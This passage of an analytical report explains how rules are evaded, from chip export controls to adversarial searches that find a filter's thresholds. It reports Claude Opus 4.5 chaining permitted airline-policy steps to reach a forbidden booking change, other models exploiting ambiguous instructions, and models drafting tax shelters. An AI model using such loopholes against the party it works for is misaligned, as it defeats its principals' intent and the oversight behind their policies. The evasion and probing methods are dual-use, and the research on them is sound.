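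The international standard required exchanges to apply the threshold and to look for money laundering risks in their own business. Later guidance listed trades structured to avoid reporting as a high-risk pattern. An exchange could have counted its own trades as Nershi did, and could have lowered its threshold or screened some smaller trades. The bunching persisted throughout the two months, so most exchanges apparently did too little.

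### AI chips that met the 2022 limits

Cryptocurrency customers can only adjust the size of a trade, but a manufacturer can redesign its product. This happened after October 2022, when the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

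- a performance score of 4,800 or more, and
- an interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a score of 300 × 16 = 4,800. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, used the highest values the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure for both figures.

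The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could comply by slowing the interconnect and leaving computing performance unchanged. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade news service, Nvidia developed the A800 and H800 to comply. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as legal and says the bureau believed that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

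Whether this was evasion depends on what the threshold was for. The officials wanted to keep China from training advanced AI with military uses, and they said the new chips were still good for that. By that account, Nvidia was selling what the rule was meant to block, but the wording allowed the sales because it left out much of what the officials cared about. From the company's side, a published limit looks like a statement of what it may sell, and the bureau had also said that it did not want to interfere unduly with trade.

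### Performance density and a notification zone

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the interconnect condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Officials also had to consider that a buyer who can't get one powerful chip may buy several weaker ones, since a large AI system uses many chips anyway. The 2022 rule already added up the scores of all chips on one circuit board, but a buyer could use more boards.

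According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the performance limit from 4,800 to 1,600 to catch these weaker chips. A lower limit alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued products, which they did not want to control, so they added performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Newer designs pack more performance into the same area, so density separates modern chips from old ones with the same score.

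For data centre chips going to China, the 2023 rule required

- a licence if the score was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92;
- a notification if the score was from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

An exporter of a chip in the notification zone had to notify the bureau before the first shipment and wait 25 days for a possible objection. This made the 4,800 threshold less abrupt, because exporters could no longer ship a chip just below it without the bureau's knowledge. Four hypothetical chips show how the tests worked together.

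| Chip | Score | Area (mm²) | Density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,780 | 800 | 5.98 | Licence |
| B | 4,000 | 800 | 5.00 | Notification |
| C | 2,390 | 800 | 2.99 | Neither |
| D | 2,390 | 400 | 5.98 | Licence |

Two of chip D do the work of one chip A with the same total amount of silicon. The density test stops buyers from replacing A with two Ds, and Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a law firm's summary, gives this workaround as the reason for the test. Chip C has the same score as D but needs neither a licence nor a notification, because its designer used twice as much silicon to reach that score. A buyer can still collect many Cs, but has to pay for twice as much silicon as the same number of Ds would use. Adding cheap older silicon to the package doesn't lower the measured density, because the area counts only silicon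 made with modern transistor designs.

The revision also had gaps. A design like C could be exported freely, and the rule no longer limited its interconnect. None of the tests measured how fast a chip reads its memory, so a designer could also shift a chip's value towards memory speed. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres escaped control below 4,800 and needed only a notification above that. Officials could check the hardware for data centre features, which are costly to leave out if customers want them, but the seller decides how to market the chip.

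Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet US export limits for China. The Trump administration stopped its export in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### A higher limit for chips already on sale

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales to China of two stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now considers applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a score below 21,000, more than four times the old limit, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500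 gigabytes per second.

This rule loosened the controls, but it is harder to design around than its predecessors. A chip that exceeds either number fails, so slowing only one component is not enough. Memory speed, which the 2023 tests did not cover, now counts. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment, so officials no longer depend on the manufacturer's published specifications.

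Other conditions make it difficult to build a chip just to stay under the threshold. The new policy covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the exporter must explain any change in specifications since launch. For each product, the total performance shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. A chip made only for China would have no US sales, so its limit would be zero.

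A chip below the limit is also less certain to be exportable than it was in 2022, because officials can still refuse a licence. That weakens the incentive to redesign chips, but it also leaves exporters less sure of what they may sell.

### Buying or renting chips abroad

Limiting which chips enter China does not by itself stop a Chinese company from using chips elsewhere. The 2023 revision covered purchases by foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a broader worldwide licensing scheme from that January. The scheme had repeated older guidance, so the announcement left doubt about that guidance too. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that subsidiaries still needed licences wherever they were.

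Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raises the possibility that Chinese firms had bought advanced chips without licences, but also reports that officials disputed whether a gap had existed. Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reports that lawyers described the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. Both views may be partly right. If the wording of a rule covers a purchase but exporters believe nobody will object to it, the effect for a time is much the same as a gap.

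The export rules plainly did not cover renting. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent time on advanced chips from cloud providers, including American ones. The provider keeps the chips, so there is no export to check. In the terms of the shop example, this is shifting value, because the customer gets the computing without the hardware delivery that the rule measured.

The bureau did not act on this until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The limit is a combined score of 12,000,000, which equals 2,500 chips at the 2022 limit of 4,800, or about 570 at the January 2026 limit of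 21,000. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator can't import chips for local customers and then use them to serve Chinese ones. To stop chips from reaching China through other countries, the rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers.

If the limit applied to each data centre separately, operators could stay under it by spreading the work over several sites. The rule therefore counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one system. A customer can still rent below the limit at several unlinked sites, which may be good enough for many small jobs. But unlinked sites don't provide the pooled computing needed for a single large training run, the use that worries officials most.

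Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule would count them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers. But the exact limit may matter less than it did for chip designs. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, so an operator just under 12,000,000 can't be certain of avoiding them.

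## Reaching a forbidden result through permitted steps

A customer who splits a refund of 180 into two of 90 makes the same permitted transaction twice. Customers can also combine different transactions. The most laborious way round the shop's refund rule was to exchange the phone for a coat and then return the coat for cash. The shop doesn't pay cash for a phone in either step, so someone who reads its rules one at a time will not find the gap.

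### States and paths

The gap becomes visible if the shop is drawn as a set of states joined by actions. Three states matter here:

- P: the customer has the phone and no receipt.
- C: the shop has the phone, and the customer has a coat worth 180.
- M: the shop has the phone and the coat, and the customer has 180 in cash.

A shop's till flags refunds on a phone because the owner wants a manager to approve them. But the rule covers only direct refunds, so a customer can get the money without a manager's approval by exchanging the phone for another item and then returning that item. The till flags neither step.

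Rewriting the product condition would not help. When the customer returns the coat, the till records a refund of 180 on a coat, with the genuine receipt that the shop issued at the exchange. An honest customer returning a coat would produce the same record. The two cases differ in how the customer got the coat, which is shown in an earlier record that the till does not check.

In general, let s₀ be the starting state and F the set of states that the author wants to rule out. Each rule allows or blocks a single step. Evasion is then a path

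s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, with every step allowed and sₙ in F.

To keep the system out of F, the rules have to block at least one step on every such path, since an evader needs only one unblocked path. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its steps, and the evasion cost is that of the lowest-cost path. Suppose the exchange costs the customer 5 in trouble and the return costs 3, which gives the 8 in the earlier table. If the shop then starts swapping phones for gift cards (1) and gift cards for cash (2), the lowest cost of a path through an exchange drops to 3, although the refund rule has not changed. Adding a permitted action or an exception can never raise the evasion cost.

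Longer sequences of permitted steps are hard to check by hand, though software can search them. A shop with ten kinds of transaction has 100 possible sequences of two transactions and 1,000 of three.

People or programs can also reach a forbidden result through permitted steps without meaning to. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a sample underwriting process in which an AI agent helps prepare a case, and a fixed step then uses a number derived from the evidence in the file to decide who has the authority to approve it. Several earlier components each remove one flagged issue, as the rules allow, but together these removals change the number enough to send the case to the wrong level of authority. According to the paper, a monitor that checks one step at a time has "not a weak signal but none at all" of the violation.

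### Changing an unchangeable airline booking

*System Card* (2025), the AI company Anthropic's test report on its language model Claude Opus 4.5, contains a well-documented example. In one test, τ²-bench from the company Sierra, a model acts as a customer service agent. It gets a written policy and software tools for looking up and changing records, while a second language model plays the customer.

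The simulated airline does not let customers change the flights on a basic economy booking. Opus 4.5 combined two other rules, which let customers move any booking to another cabin class and let customers in the higher classes change flights.

| Step | Booking afterwards | Why the policy allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Basic economy, old flight | |
| Upgrade the cabin | Economy, old flight | Any booking may change cabin |
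| Change the flight | Economy, new flight | Economy bookings may change flights |
| Downgrade (optional) | Basic economy, new flight | Any booking may change cabin |

A customer who takes all three steps ends up with a basic economy booking on a different flight, which is what a direct change would have produced.

The second loophole was to cancel the booking and make a new one for the desired dates. In the model's written reasoning, this did not count as a "modification", the word used in the policy. The loophole works only if the airline permits the cancellation, for example within 24 hours of booking.

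Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and the behaviour persisted across several versions tested during development. Anthropic thought empathy drove the behaviour, because the model's reasoning contained remarks such as "This is heartbreaking" about a customer who had lost a relative. Such remarks are suggestive, but they do not prove that empathy was the cause.

The model lost marks for these solutions because the answer key listed refusal as the correct response. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the original version of the test, explains that the scoring compares the final state of the database with a single expected outcome. The scoring therefore checks the final result, while the airline's policy mostly regulates the steps taken to reach it.

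Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, on which Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% instead of about 70%. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and grading, so that rise does not measure the effect of the loopholes. The older Opus 4.1 gained almost as much, rising from 63% to 77.9%.

The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one. In the graph, the new wording put the end state itself off limits, much as purpose clauses do in law, whereas the original policy blocked only one arrow. Anthropic gives no figures for this test, so it is hard to know how reliably the wording works. The company advises businesses to write precise policies, particularly when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it.

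### An audit of the airline and retail policies

In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026), who works at the travel technology company Amadeus, examined how common such problems are in the same test. Cao uses "loophole" more broadly than this report does, for any point where a policy's text lets a competent agent justify more than one action. Some of these points are just ambiguities that nobody would exploit.

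Before looking at any results, Cao audited the clauses, checking whether each one covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, fit with other clauses and relied on unstated assumptions. Cao then looked at tasks that models had failed. A task counted as affected if the model had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous or silent, and a competent human agent could have defended the same decision.

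Cao found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline policy and 2 in a retail policy, and sorted them using a five-class scheme. The counts below come from the paper's full catalogue.

| Class | Example | Loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: the policy does not cover the situation | Does cancelling and rebooking count as a forbidden change? | 4 |
| Silent on an edge: the policy omits a boundary case | Can a customer who keeps the booking get compensation for a delay? | 6 |
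| Conflicting clauses: two clear rules contradict each other | None that met the definition | 0 |
| Implicit precondition: a rule depends on something undefined | When do the "last 24 hours" start? | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity: the policy leaves open whether permitted steps may follow one another | May a customer upgrade and then change flights? | 3 |

GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times. Loopholes affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks. The models succeeded in 37% of their runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% of those on the other airline tasks.

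Only four of the seven tasks involve a path around a ban on changes; the other three involve compensation for delays. The models succeeded in 21 of 48 runs (44%) on the four path tasks, so most of the drop comes from the compensation tasks. The sample is small, and success depended partly on which interpretation the answer key's writer preferred. GPT-5, which tried workarounds most often, succeeded in 5 of its 16 runs on the path tasks, while the more cautious Kimi succeeded in 9.

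The retail result is useful because the retail policy has gaps too. For example, it does not state whether a customer may return an order after modifying it. But modifying an order takes it out of the "pending" status, and the software then rejects any further change. In the graph, the first step leads to a state with no arrows out, so no second step can follow. By contrast, an airline booking keeps its status after a change, and the airline policy warns that the software does not check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation.

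Cao suggests that loopholes become exploitable when a policy is too complex for the software to enforce. That seems plausible, but the audit covered only two policies, and the simpler one was also more strictly enforced, so the audit can't separate the effect of complexity from that of enforcement. The shop's owner could copy the retail design by refusing cash for exchanged goods, but this would annoy customers who exchange a coat and find that the new one doesn't fit.

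Cao proposes one-sentence fixes but did not rerun the models with tighter policies, so the audit does not show how much better wording would help. Under the fix for the upgrade path, the agent should not suggest an upgrade as a way to unlock a forbidden change unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This would make the agents more consistent, but unlike Anthropic's wording, which closed the path for everyone, it would still let any customer who has heard of the path use it.

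Sierra took another approach in τ³-bench, a revised version of the test. It changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified, but left both policies unchanged. A random selection of 29 tasks would have had a 1.6% chance of including all seven, which gives the audit some independent support. In one task, the simulated customer now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, while in another the customer refuses any upgrade. Cao regards these as opposite answers to the same question. That goes a little far, since a customer's refusal doesn't show whether the policy allows an upgrade, but the revision also leaves that question open for future customers.

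### Problem solving or a breach of purpose

Anthropic described the upgrade path differently in two documents. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it "insightful (and legitimate)" and presents it as the kind of creative problem solving that customers value. It adds that in other contexts, a clever path around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, where a model satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its designers did not intend. The system card praises the model's helpfulness but calls the two paths loopholes and says the policy was designed to prevent the result.

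The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, defends the behaviour as long as nobody has told the agent to follow the spirit of the rules. He writes that human agents have done the same for him in the same situation, and that an airline that dislikes it should fix the rule. His position puts the burden on the party that wrote the policy and can change it. It also protects customers, who can read the terms of a ticket but can't know what the airline intended.

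The opposing argument is that the agent works for the airline. A customer who discovers the path alone is using the options on offer, but an employee who suggests it is helping someone get around the employer's restriction. An employer also cannot list every forbidden sequence of steps in advance. If agents treat any unlisted sequence as permitted, the employer has to write much longer policies or take actions away from honest customers.

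Neither argument establishes what the airline was trying to prevent. It may want basic economy passengers to stay on their original flight whatever they pay, perhaps to make demand predictable. In that case, upgrading first and changing afterwards is evasion. But it may only want to stop people from getting flexibility at the lowest fare. A customer who upgrades to economy and then changes flights has paid for that flexibility, so the change is not target conduct.

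At least one real airline has chosen the second policy. A United spokesperson told the travel magazine AFAR that basic economy customers can pay to upgrade to a standard economy ticket and then reschedule (*United Airlines Is Changing Its Cancellation Policy Again*). The travel site The Points Guy reports that after the first 24 hours, customers must buy this upgrade to change their trip. United therefore offers customers the same two steps that lost Opus 4.5 marks. This does not establish what the simulated airline wanted, but it shows that an airline can ban changes to basic economy tickets and still let customers pay for an upgrade that allows them.

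The optional third step is harder to defend. If the airline refunds the difference when the customer downgrades again, the customer has changed flights without paying for a flexible ticket, which defeats either purpose. A free upgrade would have the same effect. The price of the workaround is therefore good evidence of whether the rule's author intended to allow it, because an author who wanted the restriction to matter would be unlikely to leave a free way around it on purpose.

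The test's own materials give mixed evidence on whether such paths are legitimate. In an example from the original paper by Yao and colleagues, the agent refuses to change a basic economy booking, then offers to cancel it and book a new one because the customer had booked less than 24 hours earlier. The designers evidently considered that path legitimate, at least within that window. The answer key in τ²-bench was inconsistent about the upgrade path. In one task the correct response was to upgrade and then change flights, and in another it was to refuse, although the policy was the same.

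The answer key is not reliable in general. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned-up version of the original airline test that keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. It drops some of the others because their answers contradict the policy. Yao and colleagues also say they made the policies as simple as they could, so they may never have considered the upgrade path.

A real airline would leave better evidence. Its fare pages might advertise the upgrade as a way to change flights, or its staff training might forbid agents to suggest it. If the airline has known about the path for years and still charges for the upgrade, it has probably accepted the practice. An agent that finds no such evidence can ask a supervisor. The simulated airline allowed this, and in one of the cancel-and-rebook tasks the expected answer was to transfer the customer to a human.

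## How adversaries find the gaps

How hard it is to find a gap depends mainly on what the adversary can see. An adversary who has the text of a rule can look for what it leaves out. Without the text, they can still submit cases and observe the decisions, and they learn more from each case if the system also returns a score.

### Reading the rule

A reader can look for gaps by asking of each clause in a rule what would stop it from catching the target conduct. Applying this method to the shop's refund rule reveals all four of its gaps. Uetz and colleagues searched public detection rules in much the same way.

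The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in *New Book* that even carefully designed rules are incomplete or inconsistent, so people who want to subvert a system will find ways to do it. A patient reader can find most of the gaps in a short rule. But tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages, and a gap may depend on two provisions that nobody has read side by side.

Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, argues that machines can find legal loopholes before lawyers do. He starts with the model checker, a program that uses logic to search other software for faults. Microsoft used one to catch faulty device drivers before release. But a model checker needs its rules in a formal language, and most law is written in ordinary prose.

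### Secret rules, open review and legal notice

Keeping a rule secret means an adversary must pay to find a gap as well as to use it, but they pay to find it only once. Suppose a customer spends 50 on wasted trips before discovering that the till ignores the word "handset", and using that gap costs 1 per phone. A customer with one phone then pays 51 instead of 1, which may be enough to put them off, while a gang with 100 phones pays only 1.50 per phone. Secrecy therefore works better against occasional evaders than against organized ones, and it stops working once somebody shares the gap.

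*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) gives a rough idea of what it costs to work out the details that public descriptions of tax shelters omit. The researchers reconstructed 36 known strategies from public sources, mostly notices from the US Internal Revenue Service, which leave out the working details so as not to give taxpayers a roadmap. Filling them in took a tax expert at least nine hours per strategy, and many such experts charge more than 1,000 dollars an hour. About 9,000 dollars is a real obstacle for a small business but a minor expense for a company hoping to save millions. The researchers published only five of the 36 strategies.

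Keeping rules secret also shuts out people who would report gaps. Uetz and colleagues could send corrections to the Sigma project because its rules are public. But open review can attract more comments than reviewers can handle, and a comment that identifies a real gap helps little if nobody reads it in time. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS and the Treasury are receiving an overwhelming number of public comments, many of them written by AI.

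Many rules can't realistically be kept secret. An exporter can't apply for a licence without knowing which chips need one, and it would be unfair to punish people under a rule they had no way to know. But people can obey the law against money laundering without seeing a bank's monitoring rules. An authority can often publish what it forbids while keeping its detection methods secret. The shop could post a sign saying that refunds above 100 need proof of purchase without revealing which product names the till recognizes.

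I don't think rules should always be published or always be kept secret. People who have to comply with a rule are entitled to see it, but the case for secrecy is strongest for rules used in detection, where it delays evasion. The length of the delay depends on how quickly an outsider can work out the rule from its decisions.

### Trials with yes-or-no answers

Suppose the shop has not published its limit of 100, and a customer can ask the clerk to ring up a refund and then cancel it. The customer knows only that the largest amount the till accepts without a flag is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Trying the middle of the remaining range each time finds the limit in at most ten trials, while trying every amount in turn could take 999.

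| Trial | Amount | Flag? | Limit must lie in | Values left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | Yes | 1–500 | 500 |
| 2 | 251 | Yes | 1–250 | 250 |
| 3 | 126 | Yes | 1–125 | 125 |
| 4 | 63 | No | 63–125 | 63 |
| 5 | 95 | No | 95–125 | 31 |
| 6 | 111 | Yes | 95–110 | 16 |
| 7 | 103 | Yes | 95–102 | 8 |
| 8 | 99 | No | 99–102 | 4 |
| 9 | 101 | Yes | 99–100 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | No | 100 | 1 |

Ten trials are enough wherever the limit lies, because each one at least halves the range, apart from rounding, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Nine are too few, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. A million possible values would need 20 trials. The method relies on the values having an order, so that a till that accepts 100 also accepts 99. Product names have no such order, so a customer can't find "handset" by repeatedly halving the dictionary.

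### How many trials a cheap evasion takes

Most rules look at several properties at once. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many trials an adversary needs to evade such a rule. Their adversary knows which properties the system might use and how much it would lose by changing each one. It starts with one flagged case and one unflagged case, and can submit any other case and see the decision. It aims to find an unflagged case at or near the smallest possible loss, which may not require working out the whole rule. Lowd and Meek call a search efficient if the number of trials grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes searches where the number of trials doubles with every added property.

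Their lowest cost differs slightly from the evasion cost C(R) because they don't separately require the new case to still be target conduct. The cost function has to account for that by assigning useless changes a high cost.

A rule that joins simple yes-or-no conditions with AND is easy to work out. The adversary starts with a flagged case, changes one property, checks the decision, then changes it back and moves on to the next. If the flag disappears, that property is in the rule. This takes n trials for n properties, so 50 trials are enough to find a secret rule that uses five of 50 properties. The adversary can then pick the easiest condition to defeat. For a rule that uses OR, the adversary starts with an unflagged case and looks for changes that make the flag appear.

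Gaps in other rules are much harder to find. Lowd and Meek give the example of a rule that flags every case except two, where the adversary knows one of the two but the other would suit the adversary better. The system's answers give no clue to the better case, so the adversary has to guess. With 30 yes-or-no properties, there are over a billion cases to try. A gap can therefore be very easy to use but practically impossible to find by trials, as with an exception for anyone who gives a long secret code.

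Points systems lie in between. If the properties can vary continuously and the cost of each change is proportional to its size, the search goes as follows.

1. Start from the flagged case and change its properties one by one to match the unflagged case. When the decision flips, the last property changed must carry points. This takes at most n trials.
2. Adjust that property by repeated halving until the case is almost exactly at the threshold.
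3. Move a known distance from the threshold and find out how far each other property has to change to flip the decision. The shorter the distance, the more points the property carries.
4. Go back to the original case and change only the property that removes the most points per unit of cost.

The adversary needs to change only one property, because the same effort spent on any other would remove fewer points. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the least possible effort as the adversary likes, in an efficient number of trials.

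Words in an email are either present or absent, so an adversary can't adjust them gradually. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the decision is then computationally intractable in the worst case. But if all changes count equally, the adversary can still find an evasion that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from an unflagged email and lists the changes that turn the original spam into it. It then undoes any unnecessary change, replaces two changes with one wherever the email would stay unflagged, and stops when neither step helps. If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes could replace two of the current ones, so the search would not have stopped.

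Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters built from 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list.

| Words the adversary could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
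| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

In every row, the median evasion cost at most 17% more than the cheapest one possible, and the worst cost 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the adversary could not start the search because it found no first word that mattered, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Both filters learned their weights from data, but the search would work just as well on weights set by people, because it requires only that the filter add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold.

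Lowd and Meek's method takes thousands of trials, but they designed it to be easy to analyze and expected that someone who knew the field could manage with far fewer. Using the shorter word lists already cut the number by about 90%, though this meant changing a few more words.

### When the system reveals a score

Suppose a web request matches three critical rules worth 5 points each, and the firewall blocks any request that scores 5 or more. If an adversary changes the request so that it no longer matches one or two of the rules, it is still blocked, so the adversary can't tell those changes from useless ones. If the firewall also returns the score, the adversary sees it fall from 15 to 10 after the first match is removed and knows the change helped.

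An adversary who can see a score can use guided search, in which a program proposes a change, tests the new case, keeps the change if the score has improved, and repeats. If there are 20 possible changes and three particular ones are needed, testing each separately takes 20 trials with a score, while trying every set of three with only yes-or-no answers could take 1,140. An adversary without a score can sometimes avoid trying every set by making all 20 changes at once and undoing them one at a time, as in Lowd and Meek's search, but only if a case with all 20 changes gets through.

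The search can get stuck when a useful change looks bad at first. Splitting a refund might raise its score, because the system penalizes repeated refunds, and the score might fall only after a further change. Search programs deal with this by accepting some changes that raise the score or by developing several candidates side by side. Researchers have used such searches against web firewalls.

A falling score also doesn't show that the altered case still achieves the adversary's goal. An empty spam message will pass most filters, but it is useless to the spammer. Adversaries therefore need a way to check that the benefit survives, and the quality of that check matters a great deal once language models start proposing the changes.

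### Language models with an ambiguous instruction

Random changes mostly produce nonsense, but a language model can read a rule and suggest a sensible change. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested a modest version of this ability in three kinds of scenario, giving 14 models a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it.

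In the simplest scenario, the model owns several objects, has to keep as many as possible, and must comply when a user asks for "some". Giving one object meets the literal request, but the user probably wants more. Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered "more than one", so it had not simply misunderstood the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, while the Qwen models usually gave more. For the models that used the loophole, the price of the objects and the number in stock made little difference.

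The second kind of scenario used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". Suppose a tax of 30% applies to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and everyone else pays 10%. An unmarried donor in New York owes 30% on one reading and 10% on the other. The researchers also swapped the percentages to catch models that always read the sentence the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched readings to its advantage most often, but far from always.

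A card game with the same structure gave clearer evidence than the tax cases. In the tax cases, several models thought the government would prefer the client to pay less, often because they reasoned that high taxes hurt the economy, so they may have seen no conflict to exploit. In the third kind of scenario, a set of 36 short stories from earlier research on people, the models that had given away one object also chose the loophole more often.

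A language model extracted the numbers from the answers, and a comparison was then enough to determine whether the tested model had used the loophole. The researchers had put the ambiguity in a short instruction and supplied the motive, so the results show that some models will use a gap when they come across one, but not whether models can discover or recall a real loophole. The models tested are also old by now.

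### Language models and tax strategies

In a harder test, Blair-Stanek and colleagues examined whether models could judge a tax strategy, fill in a missing step, and devise a whole strategy.

The most informative test in the judging task used 36 strategies that the researchers had deliberately broken by replacing one step. The models had to say whether each was at least "viable", roughly meaning that a taxpayer could defend it well enough to avoid penalties, and none was. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 as viable, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. None of the three called a broken strategy "correct", the stricter standard, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because the researchers had revised the broken steps until the models stopped doing so.

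In the second task, the models filled in 144 missing steps, one at a time. The best results matched the original step in slightly over half the cases. The model o3 graded the answers. In an earlier check, grades from its predecessor, o1, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a human expert's (1 would be perfect agreement).

For the third task, two older models each wrote 36 complete strategies, and a human expert graded them from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o1-preview received full marks on 11 strategies and Claude 3.5 on 7. The prompts contained the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, all taken from a known strategy, so the models did not have to find the few pages that mattered among hundreds of thousands.

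One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new and, like the airline booking, depends on the order of the steps. A fund makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet while the taxpayer has the largest share, so the taxpayer gets most of the loss. The other members then put in more money, and the fund closes the winning bet in the same tax year, so most of the gain goes to them. The taxpayer ends up with a deduction much larger than the matching income.

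The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier trace of it. They think the model is unlikely to have seen a private tax plan. Models also seem to have relied little on recall in general, since one that remembered the known strategies could have earned full marks by repeating them. This is the best evidence of discovery in the four language-model studies discussed here.

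It is less clear that o1-preview found a real gap. A grade of 3 was supposed to mean that the strategy worked legally. But TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes a later article in which the same three researchers say the strategy would probably lose in court and likely has to be reported to the IRS. They still see it as a warning about what AI could do to tax revenue, and in Tax Notes (2022) they had already proposed that lawmakers use a similar search to check draft legislation.

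Replacing the expert with a model would have made the results much less reliable. When newer models graded a sample of the complete strategies, the rank correlation between their grades and the expert's was only 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5, and 0.30 for Claude 4. Claude 4 gave a higher grade than the expert half the time.

### Procedural tactics in a simulated court

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) studies ways to wear down an opponent in court without breaking a procedural rule. In its simulation, a plaintiff and a defendant choose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A program applies the procedural rules, and a simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with set probabilities.

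Badhe compared four ways of choosing moves. With settlements counted as half a win, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) won 74% of the time, a combination of a simple learning program and GPT-4o won 57%, GPT-4o alone won 43%, and a hand-written strategy won 25%. But the order depends on the method of comparison. Ratings based on games among all four put the trained program about level with the hand-written strategy and well below the other two.

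One tactic that emerged was to keep requesting moderate numbers of documents while making settlement offers. Each request is permissible, but together they run up the other side's costs. The trained program found this tactic without anyone programming the sequence and without legal texts to draw on, whereas GPT-4o's training data may well have included such tactics. It was a discovery only in a limited sense, though, because the program's reward rose directly with the opponent's burden, so it is not surprising that it learned to create burdens.

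Badhe relied on the simulator alone to determine what counted as success and did not compare the results with real cases. The score for exploitative play is also hard to interpret. It was highest for the hand-written strategy, which lost most often. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably lowered the score, but the reported averages barely change, from 24.6 at the most lenient setting to 25.7 at the strictest.

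### Rediscovering loopholes that regulators closed

The largest of these studies, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), used 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers made 32 historical systems by taking real regulations and removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 were synthetic systems in which the researchers and a language model planted loopholes. The last 20 retold the synthetic ones in fictional worlds.

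The main model, Qwen3-30B, saw the text of the rules and how outcomes would score. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. In each round of training:

1. The model wrote a group of plans.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out their consequences and scored the result.
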